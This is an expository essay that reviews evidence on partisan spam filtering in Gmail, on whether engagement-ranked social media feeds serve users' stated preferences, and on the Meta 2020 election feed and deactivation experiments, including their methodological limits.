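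Testing emails that are identical except for the link is a better design than comparing different campaigns' emails, because only the link can explain a difference in filtering. It still does not show why Gmail flagged the link. A rule against Republicans would produce this result, but so would a blocklist that included WinRed's web address.

Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, took up the complaint on 28 August in a letter to the head of Google's parent company. In the letter, *Potential FTC Act Violations Related to Partisan Administration of Gmail* (Ferguson, 2025), he warned that partisan filtering might be an unfair or deceptive practice. He relied on press reports and public comments and presented no measurements of his own. Google said that its filters use signals such as users' spam reports and apply equally to all senders. No enforcement action over Gmail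 appears to have followed.

Spam specialists blamed WinRed's mailing lists. Krebs on Security (2025), a security news site, spoke to Koli-Lõks, an Estonian company that runs *spamtraps*, email addresses that nobody uses to sign up for anything. A sender that writes to them has probably collected addresses from the web or bought a list. WinRed emails reached the company's traps far more often than ActBlue emails. The head of SURBL, a widely used blocklist, said that its traps showed the same, and that the fundraisers had "at best" harvested the addresses and more likely bought them.

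The number of hits also depends on how much mail each side sends, so comparing hits per million messages would be fairer. Researchers can also give each campaign a different email address to check whether it passes subscribers' addresses on. The Markup did this in its 2019–20 test and found that only four of 400 sampled emails came from someone other than the expected sender. That test involved a different set of senders, several years earlier, and did not cover lists bought elsewhere.

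Later events support the blocklist explanation. In July 2026, Cameron Ellis and Lars Powell, researchers at the universities of Iowa and Alabama, published a study of donations through WinRed. Barrabi (2026), in *Email spam filters cost GOP fundraisers estimated $117M in donations last year*, reports that first-time donations were 75% below normal across Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo between 30 June and 15 September 2025. Google stopped using a blocklist on 15 September. The Blaze's opinion piece *Republican emails went to spam. Google denies it was political bias* (2026) identifies the blocklist as SURBL and says that the emails then returned to inboxes. It is highly critical of Google but concedes that the study does not establish political bias as the cause.

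A fall at three competing companies also suggests a shared cause more than a decision by Google. But it doesn't show whether SURBL was right to list WinRed. If the fundraisers had bought addresses, some of the missing donors had never asked for the emails, and the filters were meant to hide such mail.

Ellis and Powell put the total loss at $117 million, including an earlier period when only Outlook was affected. This comes to about $820 for each of the 142,126 missing donations, which seems high for a first gift in response to an email. Google disputes the study's methods.

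The blocklist cannot explain everything, however. In March 2026, months after Google dropped it, Townhall (2026) reported on a 90-day test by Inbox.GOP of more than 12,000 emails. About 64% of Democratic emails and 46% of Republican ones reached the inbox. The test accounts opened and clicked on both parties' mail equally, and Townhall took this as evidence against Google's claim that users' reports drive the filtering. But the filter also learns from the reports of millions of other users, which equal treatment by the test accounts does not cancel.

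### Campaign mail that skips the filter

Google has since let political campaigns avoid Gmail's usual spam filter. Its Gmail Verified Sender Program began on 8 September 2026, less than two months before the midterm elections. *Gmail is making it a little harder for you to ignore political* (Horne, 2026) reports that candidates, parties and other political committees can join if they meet the program's verification and security requirements. *Gmail verification program lets political campaigns escape its spam filter* (Campbell, 2026) notes that Google had proposed a pilot for campaign mail in 2022.

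Members must keep their spam rate below 0.3%. If they exceed that limit over any 14-day period, Google may suspend them for seven days or remove them, according to The Blaze's *Gmail is about to fill your inbox with political spam* (2026). In the earlier example, the campaign with a 0.2% spam rate could stay, but the one with 0.4% could lose a week of guaranteed delivery just before an election.

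The programme could also help test whether users' reports explain the gap between the parties. Once both parties' mail reaches the inbox, recipients can report messages that Gmail would previously have hidden. If Republican committees then receive more reports per message, reports could explain much of the earlier gap. If the rates are similar, Google's other signals become a more likely cause. The comparison would be imperfect because committees choose whether to join and opponents could sign up just to report them. Each committee can see its own rate, but only Google has the figures for both parties.

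## Whether engagement ranking gives users what they want

When a Gmail user marks a campaign email as spam, she tells the filter that she does not want it. Feeds get much less explicit feedback like this and rely mostly on implicit feedback, on the assumption that people do more of what they want. Economists call wishes inferred from behaviour *revealed preferences* and those expressed in words *stated preferences*. If the two always matched, the feed with the most engagement would also be the one users would choose for themselves.

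### An impulsive self and a reflective self

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to a party host. A guest absent-mindedly eats a whole bowl of potato chips. The host concludes that she loves them and refills the bowl, although she may have been hoping he would take it away. If she had finished a bowl of salad, he would probably have been right to refill it. Like the host, the company in their model wants only to make its users happy, but it can measure how long they stay and not how much they benefit.

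The model divides each user into an impulsive self and a reflective self. If a post appeals to the impulsive self, she moves straight on to the next one. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to stay. The outcome depends on four quantities:

- *v* is the average value of a post to the reflective self while she is still interested.
- *W* is what she would have gained by spending the same time on something else.
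- *q* is the chance, after each post, that the reflective self still wants more.
- *p* is the chance that a post hooks the impulsive self, which the paper calls "moreishness".

While the reflective self is interested, she gains v − W from each post, and this lasts for 1/(1 − q) posts on average. After that she gets nothing from further posts and loses W on each one, but she cannot leave until a post fails to hook her. This takes another p/(1 − p) posts on average. Therefore

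posts viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

The table compares three feeds with v = 2 and W = 1.

| Feed | p | q | Posts viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 5 |
| More tempting | 0.75 | 0.8 | 8 | 2 |
| More interesting | 0 | 0.875 | 8 | 8 |

Both changes lengthen the average visit from five posts to eight, but one cuts the benefit by more than half and the other raises it. A company that measured only visit length could not tell them apart.

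If the company makes the original feed steadily more tempting, visits get longer until p reaches 5/6, when the user views ten posts on average and gains nothing overall. Beyond that point, her reflective self can foresee that a visit would leave her worse off, so she stops opening the app and engagement falls to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often among the heaviest users.

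In the model, temptation can benefit the user, because more tempting posts may also be more valuable. Suppose v rises by 0.08 for every 0.1 increase in p. At p = 0.5, the user views six posts and her benefit rises from 5 to 6. At p = 0.75, she views eight, but her benefit falls back to 5. Engagement is therefore a good guide to her welfare only up to p = 0.5.

The model is based on the assumption that users are right, on reflection, about what is good for them. Someone who thinks an hour of silly videos needs no justification may not accept this. But even those who accept it need information besides behaviour to tell which kind of feed they have, and the simplest way to get it is to ask users.

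### Twitter users rate their own timelines

Smitha Milli and colleagues surveyed 806 American Twitter users, recruited in February 2023, for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, a 2025 journal article. Each participant installed a browser extension that saved the first ten tweets in their ranked timeline while covering the page so that they could not read them yet. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts the participant followed.

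Participants then rated all of these tweets, about 20 each, in random order. For each tweet, they judged the author's emotions, reported their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter. If a tweet was political, they also rated its slant, said whether the author was hostile to the opposing camp, and reported whether reading it made them feel better or worse about each side.

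The table gives the differences between the ranked and chronological tweets in standard deviations, which measure how much ratings vary from tweet to tweet.

| Rating | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Hostility to the opposing camp | not asked | +0.24 |
| Reader's feeling about the opposing camp | not asked | −0.17 |
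| Reader's feeling about their own camp | not asked | +0.08 |
| Reader wants tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Readers may misjudge an author's tone, so the researchers also had the language model GPT-4 rate the content of the tweets. The results were similar.

The last row compares the tweets Twitter's ranking selected with what users said they wanted. Users slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, but the ranking did worse than a plain chronological list on politics, where the tweets it selected also expressed the most anger. If answers are scored 1 for yes, 0 for indifferent and −1 for no, with an assumed standard deviation of 0.8, a difference of −0.18 standard deviations is equivalent to roughly seven in every hundred answers changing from yes to no. That is a modest loss of satisfaction, but Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with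 the ranked timeline.

Milli and colleagues expected the ranked timeline to make readers happier and less angry, sad or anxious, because platforms test whether their rankings bring users back. Readers felt happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious.

This design holds the user and the moment constant, which most studies of outrage on social media do not. If a study finds that angry tweets get more likes, the reason may be that people deliberately follow angry accounts. Here the list of followed accounts was the same for both sets of tweets. The ranked timeline could also include strangers' tweets, however, so the difference combines the effect of reordering tweets from followed accounts with the effect of adding tweets from unfamiliar ones. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national survey, and they had to judge every tweet, including those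 they would normally have scrolled past.

The reports about the opposing camp describe a reaction to one tweet, seconds after reading it, and not a lasting change in attitudes.

### Ranking by stated preference

Milli and colleagues then used the ratings to build a third timeline for each person. It contained the ten tweets that the person most wanted to see, out of the 20 or so already collected, with ties broken at random. This timeline had less anger, sadness and anxiety, more happiness, and less hostility between the political camps than the one Twitter ranked.

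But the new timeline mainly reduced attacks on the reader's own camp, while attacks on the other camp stayed about as common as in Twitter's ranking. People had mostly rejected tweets from the other camp, especially tweets attacking their own. Readers' feelings about the two camps did not differ significantly between this timeline and Twitter's.

Ranking posts by what people say they want may therefore strengthen an echo chamber while making it more pleasant. An earlier study of Facebook, which Milli and colleagues discuss, found the opposite for race and religion. Ranking by engagement increased people's exposure to their own group, while ranking by stated preference reduced it. People may favour their own political side more deliberately than they favour their own race, or they may be more willing to admit to it.

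The researchers largely avoided the drawback by changing how they broke ties. If a user says yes to 14 tweets and the timeline has room for ten, her answers don't determine which four to leave out. When the researchers dropped hostile tweets first, hostility fell sharply without increasing people's exposure to their own side. This was a simulation with only about 20 tweets per person, half of which Twitter had chosen for engagement. A platform could search a much larger pool for civil posts from the other side, which users might be more willing to read.

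Companies already use some stated preferences. They survey users about individual posts, train models to predict the answers, and add the predictions to the ranking. The main technical difficulty is that people answer surveys far less often than they click. Advertising revenue also gives companies a reason to prefer whatever keeps people on the platform longer.

### Values and replies on X

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared X's feed with users' values rather than their opinions of particular posts. They recruited 715 American users of X in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Participants completed an inventory of 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and personal security. A browser extension collected their "For You" feed and the posts available from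 accounts they followed, and a language model trained on human judgements labelled the values each post expressed.

The researchers looked at which values made a followed account's post more likely to appear in the For You feed. They compared these with each person's own ranking of the values, using a correlation that runs from −1 (opposite order) to +1 (same order). The posts available from followed accounts matched people's values fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.30 and no difference between the parties. For the values that X's ranking amplified, the average was −0.15. People had chosen accounts that broadly shared their values, but the ranking tended to select posts that fitted those values less well.

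To explain this, the researchers examined which posts people responded to in the following 24 hours.

| Correlation with users' own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values amplified by the ranking | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Values in posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Values in posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Values in posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

Likes and reposts matched people's values in both parties. Stanford HAI therefore overstates the finding when it writes in its summary that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. Only replies broke this pattern, and they made up 6.8% of responses, but Twitter's 2023 formula gave a predicted reply 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest a feedback loop in which Democrats reply to posts that offend them, the system learns to predict more such replies, and it then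 shows them more such posts.

This explanation is plausible but is based on little data. The researchers recorded 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, so 6.8% of them would be about 65 replies. The study is also observational, and nobody outside the company knows whether the 2023 weights still applied in late 2024. The researchers call for a causal test.

X's ranking could produce similar numbers by favouring the same values for everyone, without learning what offends each user. Across the sample, it favoured posts expressing tradition, security and obedience to rules, and disfavoured those expressing care for others or for nature. If most people rate caring highly, this would lower the match for nearly everyone, and most of all for Democrats if they care less about tradition. In a replication by the same team, the match was again negative for Democrats (−0.20) but slightly positive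 for Republicans (0.04), so the evidence for a difference between the parties is stronger than the evidence that X's ranking runs counter to the values of both.

Users may also want to see posts that don't match their values. Someone who cares about nature, for example, may want to read a post by a politician who plans to drain a wetland. Milli and colleagues asked more directly whether users want the posts that engagement ranking shows them.

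Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, responded to this study by calling its findings "no longer true" and saying that the July 2026 boost for friends' posts had cut ragebait. Neither 404 Media nor Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* reported any independent check of his claim. Engadget's reporter wrote that his own feed suggested otherwise, but that is one person's impression. The study cannot test the claim because its data are almost two years older than the change. Repeating it with the same browser extension would be a reasonable test if the researchers also counted ragebait directly.

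### Limits that people set for themselves

If people scroll on impulse more than they want to, some of them should want help to stop. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022), in *Digital Addiction*, tested this in a 2020 experiment with about 2,000 American adults. Participants installed an app that recorded how long they used Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. A randomly chosen group could also use the app to set a daily time limit for each. Changes to a limit took effect only the next day, so people usually could not lift it when they were tempted to keep scrolling.

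Participants were not paid to set limits on their phone use, but 78% set limits that actually restricted it and kept using them into the final weeks. Access to the limit-setting feature reduced use by an average of 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. Participants were willing to give up an average of $4.20 for three more weeks of access, which people with no self-control problem would have no reason to do.

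In another part of the experiment, the researchers paid some participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day. It was still 19 minutes lower in the three weeks after the payments ended and 12 minutes lower in the next three, which suggests using these apps is partly a habit. Allcott and colleagues combined both results in an economic model and estimated that self-control problems, made worse by habit, accounted for 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. This estimate is less certain than the 22-minute figure because it depends on assumptions about how habits build up and fade.

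The effect of self-control problems also varied widely between participants. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief about the same experiment, reports that they added less than ten minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. People can overuse the apps and still be better off with them than without them. The brief puts the cost of overuse at about $20 billion a year for all American users, and cites estimates that a single platform is worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion to them. Paying participants to cut down improved their concentration but had no significant effect on their happiness, anxiety or depression.

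The participants had volunteered, and the surveys guided them through setting limits that matched the screen time they said they wanted. Just adding a limit button to an app would probably have a smaller effect. The experiment also left the feeds unchanged, so it cannot show how much of the overuse comes from engagement ranking. People could presumably also scroll too long through a chronological feed.

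### Paying for everyone to leave

People may also use a platform against their wishes for reasons other than poor self-control. A student who dislikes Instagram may sensibly stay on it because all her friends make their plans there. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, describe this as a trap in which people use a product because others do, although they would prefer that it did not exist.

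The researchers tested the idea with more than 1,000 American college students. They first asked how much each student would need to be paid to deactivate an account for four weeks while everyone else kept using theirs. They then asked how much the student would need if the other participants at the university were asked to deactivate too. Finally, they asked what students would pay, or need to be paid, to have all participants at the university deactivate together. The answers had consequences because the researchers would later make some students real offers and use these answers to decide who accepted.

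The table gives the average value users placed on four weeks of access, as reported in the team's policy brief, *Product market traps in social media* (2026). A negative value means users would pay to be rid of the platform.

| Who else deactivates | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $55 | $47 |
| Some of the other participants | $39 | $37 |
| All participants | −$24 | −$6 |

In answering the first question, users valued TikTok at $55 a month, but much of that sum reflects the disadvantage of being the one student who misses out. If everyone left together, that disadvantage would disappear, and the average user would pay for the platform to go. Non-users would pay even more, which suggests that these platforms also make life worse for people who stay off them. For comparison, only 5% of students said they would prefer a world without Maps, an app with no social side.

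The students may differ from older users, and a shared four-week break is different from a platform's permanent disappearance. The trap also need not come from ranking. Fear of missing out was the most common reason students gave for staying on a platform they wanted gone, and a chronological feed could cause that fear just as well. The study is still a serious problem for revealed preference, because even a user with perfect self-control can spend hours on something she wishes nobody had.

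*Measuring Markets for Network Goods* (Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which people valued other social apps more highly when everyone lost TikTok than when they gave it up alone. Studies that pay scattered individuals to quit may therefore be a poor guide to what would happen if a whole community quit.

### Whether stated wishes are any better

Economists have good reasons for trusting what people do over what they say. A user may tell a researcher that she wants serious reporting because it sounds respectable, then never read any. Answers also change with the question. In the study of students, 60% of TikTok users gave the platform a negative value when asked about a shared deactivation, but only 33% said they would prefer a world without it. For Instagram, 46% of users gave a negative value and 57% preferred a world without it. The two measures were strongly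 correlated across users, so the answers were not random, but it is unclear whether a third of TikTok users or well over half are in the trap.

Users' answers about recommendations can conflict even when they are sincere. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (2023) compared recommendations based on what people actually wanted with recommendations based on what they ideally wanted. People were more likely to choose the first kind and enjoyed it more, but after the second kind they felt better off, thought their time was better spent, and were more willing to pay for the service and use it again. A company would therefore build a different system depending on whether it asked users if they enjoyed the recommendations or if their time was well spent.

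The best reply to the objection is that some of the evidence against revealed preference is itself behaviour, such as setting a time limit and keeping it for 12 weeks. Allcott and colleagues argue that a participant in their study might accept one unfamiliar restriction out of politeness or confusion, but is less likely to keep renewing it for months for those reasons. When the same person scrolls past midnight and also pays for a tool to stop her, her behaviour reveals two preferences, and a company that counts only the scrolling ignores one of them.

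Survey answers also seem to predict user retention, which companies care about. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop where 18 experts on seven major content platforms agreed that using surveys about individual posts in ranking can improve retention. This is an industry consensus, not a published experiment, but the experts had little reason to overstate the value of surveys relative to clicks.

Ranking by users' stated values can also produce a feed that they recognise as theirs. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) reports two experiments in which a total of 391 people chose which of 19 values their feeds should favour. The resulting feeds differed substantially from engagement-ranked ones. Users recognised their own feed 76% of the time when it used a single value and 63% when it combined several. These figures do not show whether users preferred the feed, or whether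 they would still want it after a month.

What a system asks users about may matter as much as whether it asks them or watches their behavior. A user can want a feed with a range of political views and still say no to each post from the other side, so ranking by her answers would give her a feed she did not want. Epstein told 404 Media that he worried about "value echo chambers", though he guessed that many people do care about seeing diverse content, and said he had no data on this. A survey could ask users to judge whole feeds instead of single posts, but each answer would then give much less information about which posts to change.

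## Feed experiments run with Facebook

Researchers can test whether a feed changes what people think by randomly assigning users different feeds and surveying them afterwards. This is easiest with the help of the company that runs the feed. The largest experiments of this kind ran on Meta's Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 American election. They greatly changed what users saw, but the researchers did not detect any change in how polarised those users were.

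### The emotional contagion study

In an earlier experiment with 689,003 users, Facebook withheld some emotional posts from the feeds of randomly chosen participants for one week in January 2012. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) reported in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* that those who saw fewer positive posts went on to use fewer positive words in their own posts and slightly more negative ones. Those who saw fewer negative posts did the reverse.

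The largest effect was a change of about one word in a thousand, or 0.02 standard deviations, too small to detect without a very large sample. The researchers counted words but did not ask people how they felt, so participants may have matched the tone of the posts around them without any change of mood.

The public argument was mostly about consent. Nobody had asked the participants to agree to the experiment, and Facebook relied on the terms they had accepted when they signed up. The journal later published a note of concern that the study might not have fully followed the usual principles of informed consent, although Facebook, as a private company, was not legally bound by them.

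The 2020 experiments did ask for consent, which made their samples less typical. Meta showed invitations to 14.6 million Facebook users, and 193,880 of them (1.3%) agreed (Iyer, 2023, *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*). People who agreed tended to use Facebook more than others. The researchers weighted the survey answers to represent Facebook's users as a whole, but weighting cannot correct for unmeasured differences.

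### Three changes to the feed

Three of the experiments ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020. In each, a control group kept the normal feed while another group got an altered one, and both answered surveys before and after the election.

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) tested a chronological feed on about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users. People given this feed on Facebook spent about a fifth less time there. Iyer's primer gives the drop as 73%, but this seems to be a mix-up with another figure, since the control group used Facebook 73% more than the average American user. Iyer also reports that participants spent more time on TikTok and YouTube.

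Facebook's chronological feed contained 15% more political content than the normal feed and 69% more content from untrustworthy sources, though these sources supplied only about 3% of the normal feed. The chronological feed also had about half as much uncivil content. On this evidence, Facebook's ranking favoured uncivil content but limited content from untrustworthy sources.

A companion experiment removed all reshared posts, because resharing is how posts go viral. It involved about 23,000 Facebook users (Princeton SPIA, 2023). Their feeds contained less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources. The share of posts from friends fell by ten percentage points, and posts from groups and Pages took their place. Participants also knew slightly less about recent news, by about 0.07 standard deviations, presumably because they had been getting some of it from reshared posts.

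The third experiment dealt most directly with echo chambers. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) had Facebook lower the ranking of all posts, including non-political ones such as holiday photographs, from friends, groups and Pages that shared a participant's politics. The researchers chose the strongest reduction that would not leave some people with nearly empty feeds. The sample was 23,377 users.

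| | Normal feed | Chronological | No reshares | Fewer like-minded posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share from like-minded sources | 53.7% | 48.1% | 51.1% | 36.2% |
| Share from cross-cutting sources | 20.7% | 18.7% | 19.7% | 27.9% |
| Time spent on Facebook | – | about 20% less | about 5% less | no significant change |

The chronological feed reduced the share of posts from both political sides, because more of the feed came from moderate friends and sources with mixed audiences. Only the third experiment gave people noticeably more posts from the other side. Even in that experiment, posts from sources with no clear leaning replaced more of the missing material than posts from the other side did.

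Participants in that experiment also partly compensated for the change. They saw fewer like-minded posts but were more likely to like, comment on or share each one, and they became less likely to respond to any given post from the other side.

### The null results

None of the three changes had a statistically significant effect on affective polarisation. Each estimate was smaller than 0.03 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) extending about 0.03 on either side. The results therefore rule out average effects larger than about 0.06 standard deviations in either direction during the study.

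Nyhan and colleagues looked at eight attitudes, including affective polarisation, ideological extremity and belief in false claims. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero. The eighth, which was less precise, was 0.056 standard deviations in the direction of more partisan voting. For all eight, the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. After adjusting for the number of tests, they also found no significant effect in any of 272 combinations of outcomes and subgroups, such as people with more extreme views or less knowledge of politics.

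One likely reason is that most of what people see on Facebook is not political. The average participant in the altered group saw 92 like-minded posts a day, compared with 143 in the control group. Political content made up about 7% of what the median Facebook user saw. If the same was true of the 51 missing posts, participants saw three or four fewer like-minded political posts a day. The true number was probably higher, because they saw more political content than most users. They could also still get political news from television and friends.

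Echo chambers were also less complete than critics had feared. Nyhan and colleagues found that about a fifth of American Facebook users got more than three-quarters of their feed from like-minded sources, though that is more than 40 million people. The average effect on a mixed sample is weak evidence of what would happen to someone in an extreme echo chamber. The subgroup tests included people who had seen the most like-minded content and detected no effect, but these tests are less precise than the main one.

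### Removing political advertisements or the whole app

Two further experiments from the same project took something away from users instead of reordering their feeds. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (2025) reports that Meta hid political advertisements from a randomly chosen part of a sample of 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users for six weeks before the election. The researchers found no detectable effect on polarisation, political knowledge, turnout, campaign donations or opinions of the candidates. Most presidential advertisements had been aimed at the party's own supporters, and requests for money were the most common kind, so hiding them removed little that was meant to change anyone's mind.

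*The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) describes the other experiment, in which people left the platform altogether. The researchers recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who were willing to deactivate their accounts for money. They paid a random 27% of these users $150 to stay away for the six weeks before election day, and the rest $25 to stay away for only the first of those weeks, so the comparison covers the remaining five.

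| Effect of leaving, in standard deviations | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Affective polarisation (95% confidence interval) | −0.031 (−0.062 to 0.000) | −0.030 (−0.064 to 0.003) |
| Political participation | −0.167 | −0.090 |

Both estimates for affective polarisation pointed towards less hostility, but neither was statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes they tested. Effects on disagreement over policy were smaller than 0.04 standard deviations. Participation fell mainly because people did less online, such as posting about politics and signing petitions. Turnout did not change detectably, and the researchers could rule out effects of more than about 1.6 percentage points.

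People who left Facebook also knew less about the news, by about 0.10 standard deviations. They may have become slightly better at recognising false stories, though that result was not statistically significant. Facebook seems to have given its users both real news and misinformation.

The researchers estimated that leaving Facebook reduced self-reported support for Donald Trump by an amount equivalent to 1.3% of his voters switching to Joe Biden. The estimate narrowly missed the significance threshold they had set in advance. They also urged caution because people's opinions of Trump hardly changed, which would be odd if using Facebook had made people more likely to vote for him.

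An earlier study, before the 2018 midterm elections, had found that deactivating Facebook significantly reduced disagreement over policy, by 0.10 standard deviations. Allcott and colleagues suggest that people see so much political news during a presidential election that leaving one website makes less difference. The two studies may also have asked about different issues. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*, which covers the 2022 French presidential election, supports the earlier findings that people who leave Facebook know less about the news but feel slightly better.

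Deactivation is a much cruder test of ranking than the feed experiments because it removes friends, groups, advertisements and ranking together. People also fill the time with other things, and those who deactivated Facebook spent about eight more minutes a day on other social apps such as YouTube and Twitter, which have their own ranked feeds.

### Emergency changes to the ranking

The feed experiments compared altered feeds with Facebook's normal feed, which Facebook was changing at the time. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024) that Meta had introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" changes meant to limit the spread of false claims about election fraud. Guess and colleagues had not reported these changes.

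Bagchi and colleagues used a separate Meta dataset on views of news links and found that the share of news views that went to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% between election day and early March 2021. If the changes caused that fall, the experiment compared a chronological feed with a ranked feed that had unusually little news from untrustworthy sources, and readers could wrongly conclude that Facebook's ranking limits misinformation in ordinary times.

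A rough calculation suggests that the changes do not account for the whole difference. During the experiment, the ranked feed contained 41% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one, which is equivalent to the 69% increase above. If the chronological feed contained 100 untrustworthy posts, the ranked feed contained 59. Undoing a 24% cut would raise that to 59 ÷ 0.76, or about 78, which is still 22% less than the chronological feed. The cut also applied to only a little over half of the experiment, since the first six weeks came before the election. But the two studies defined "untrustworthy" differently, and the calculation may understate the effect of the changes because a surge of misinformation after the election could have hidden part of it.

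Guess and colleagues responded in a letter published in *Science* alongside the critique, Courthouse News reported. Their original paper had acknowledged that a different ranking system might have produced different results. Michael Wagner, whom the project had appointed as its independent observer, told the journal's editor that Facebook had publicly announced the changes but that the researchers had not discussed them much.

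The critique is weaker against the null results on polarisation. The deactivation experiment also found no significant effect on polarisation, and it ended at the election, before the fall that Bagchi and colleagues measured. The emergency changes therefore cannot explain every null result in the project, though some could still depend on the cleaner feed, since a chronological feed might reduce polarisation more when the alternative is worse.

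### Three months after years of use

Some participants had used Facebook for more than a decade. If ranking had made them more hostile during that time, switching it off for three months might not reverse the damage. Nyhan and colleagues accepted that they could not measure the effect of earlier years of use. They found that the results were no different for people who had joined more recently, but few Americans were new to Facebook by 2020.

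Effects could also be too slow for these experiments to detect. Allcott and colleagues cite an estimate that affective polarisation in America has grown by 0.021 standard deviations a year since 1978. If Facebook's feed had caused all of that growth in recent years, and removing the cause reversed it at the same rate, polarisation would fall by about 0.005 standard deviations in three months. The smallest effect on affective polarisation that Nyhan and colleagues could reliably detect was 0.019, almost four times as large.

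The experiments are much better evidence against a fast effect. If a few weeks of like-minded posts made people noticeably more hostile, and the hostility faded once the posts stopped, their surveys should have shown it. The experiments can't rule out a slow effect, although the surveys comparing age groups and countries already make it doubtful that Facebook was the main cause.

The researchers also tested only removing things that might polarise people. For ethical reasons, Nyhan and colleagues did not give anyone more like-minded content, and they warned that adding it might do more harm than removing it does good. A later experiment on X found that switching ranking on had different effects from switching it off. Stanford GSB's *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook’s Role in Driving Polarization* quotes the project's view that social media may have created polarisation in the past, even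 if changing it now would not be a "silver bullet".

A chronological feed may also be a poor alternative to test. An outside expert argued in Tech Policy Press that Facebook's posts make sense only with some ranking, because a chronological feed mixes friends' news with every post from busy groups and does nothing to restrain people who post constantly. The chronological feed's failure to reduce polarisation does not show that a better ranking would also fail.

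### Everyone else's posts stay the same

Each experiment changed the feeds of at most a few tens of thousands of people, scattered among 231 million American users. Hardly any of a participant's friends were in the experiment, so the groups had little chance to influence each other and can be compared cleanly. But for the same reason, the experiments can't show what would happen if Facebook changed its feed for everyone.

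Suppose that ranking favours angry posts, and that people write more of them because angry posts get attention. Four in ten posts by Maria's friends are angry, and ranking raises the angry share of her feed to five in ten. An experimenter moves her to a chronological feed, which orders her friends' posts by time posted, so the share falls to four in ten.

Maria's friends still have ranked feeds, though, and still get more replies when they write angry posts. If Facebook switched off ranking for everyone, they would have less reason to write that way, and perhaps only two in ten of their posts would be angry. Maria would then see three fewer angry posts in every ten than she did with ranking, but the experiment would have found a drop of only one in ten.

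The figures above are invented, but Facebook has measured effects that pass between friends. In 2010, it showed 61 million American users messages encouraging them to vote. *Social influence and political mobilization* (2017) recounts that the messages directly led about 60,000 of those users to vote, and led another 280,000 people to vote because a close friend had received one. A study that counted only votes by people who received messages would have missed more than four-fifths of the extra votes.

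Attitudes may not spread as easily as voting, so the same multiplier may not apply to polarisation. The effects these experiments miss could also partly cancel the direct ones. If a change bored people, for instance, some might move to a more hostile website and take their friends with them. But many researchers expect a change to a whole platform to do more than an experiment on individuals. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) suggest in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* that the small effects of their altered feeds might be larger if a platform adopted them, since people and publishers would then adapt what they post.

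Randomising whole groups instead of individuals would help. Facebook could give every user in some towns a new feed and leave other towns unchanged, so that most of a participant's local friends would switch feeds when she did. But national newspapers and politicians would still write for the ranked feed, and a few hundred towns would give much less statistical precision than 23,000 individuals. Only Facebook could run such an experiment, and it would have to change the feeds of people who had not volunteered, which would reopen the argument over consent.

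### Dependence on the company

Meta paid for the 2020 studies and carried out the changes. Under terms Meta agreed to, the academics registered their analysis plans before they had the data, had the final say over the analysis and the text of the papers, and took no money from Meta for the work. Meta could not block publication. However, Allcott and colleagues disclosed that nine of them had at some point received funding or fees from Meta, advised it or owned its shares.

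Wagner judged the studies rigorous and carefully checked, but said that Meta "set the agenda in ways that affected the overall independence of the researchers", as quoted in Iyer's primer. Meta was closely involved in choosing the questions and designs, and outsiders could not run an experiment that it did not want. Academics can therefore depend on the company for what they study even when they can insist on publishing unwelcome results.

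The dispute over emergency changes shows another way the researchers depended on Meta. The company did not have to declare changes to its ranking, although the researchers had to declare their plans in advance. Bagchi and colleagues note that the exact timing and effects of most of the 63 changes are still not public. They warn that a company could in theory clean up its feed because it knows researchers are studying it. They do not claim that Meta did this, and the election was reason enough for the changes.

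Outside access to data has worsened in some ways since 2020. X and Reddit restricted access in 2023, and in August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and researchers used to follow popular posts. Bagchi and colleagues found the fall in untrustworthy news with a dataset that Facebook had not updated since 2022, so nobody could use it to repeat their check for the 2024 election.

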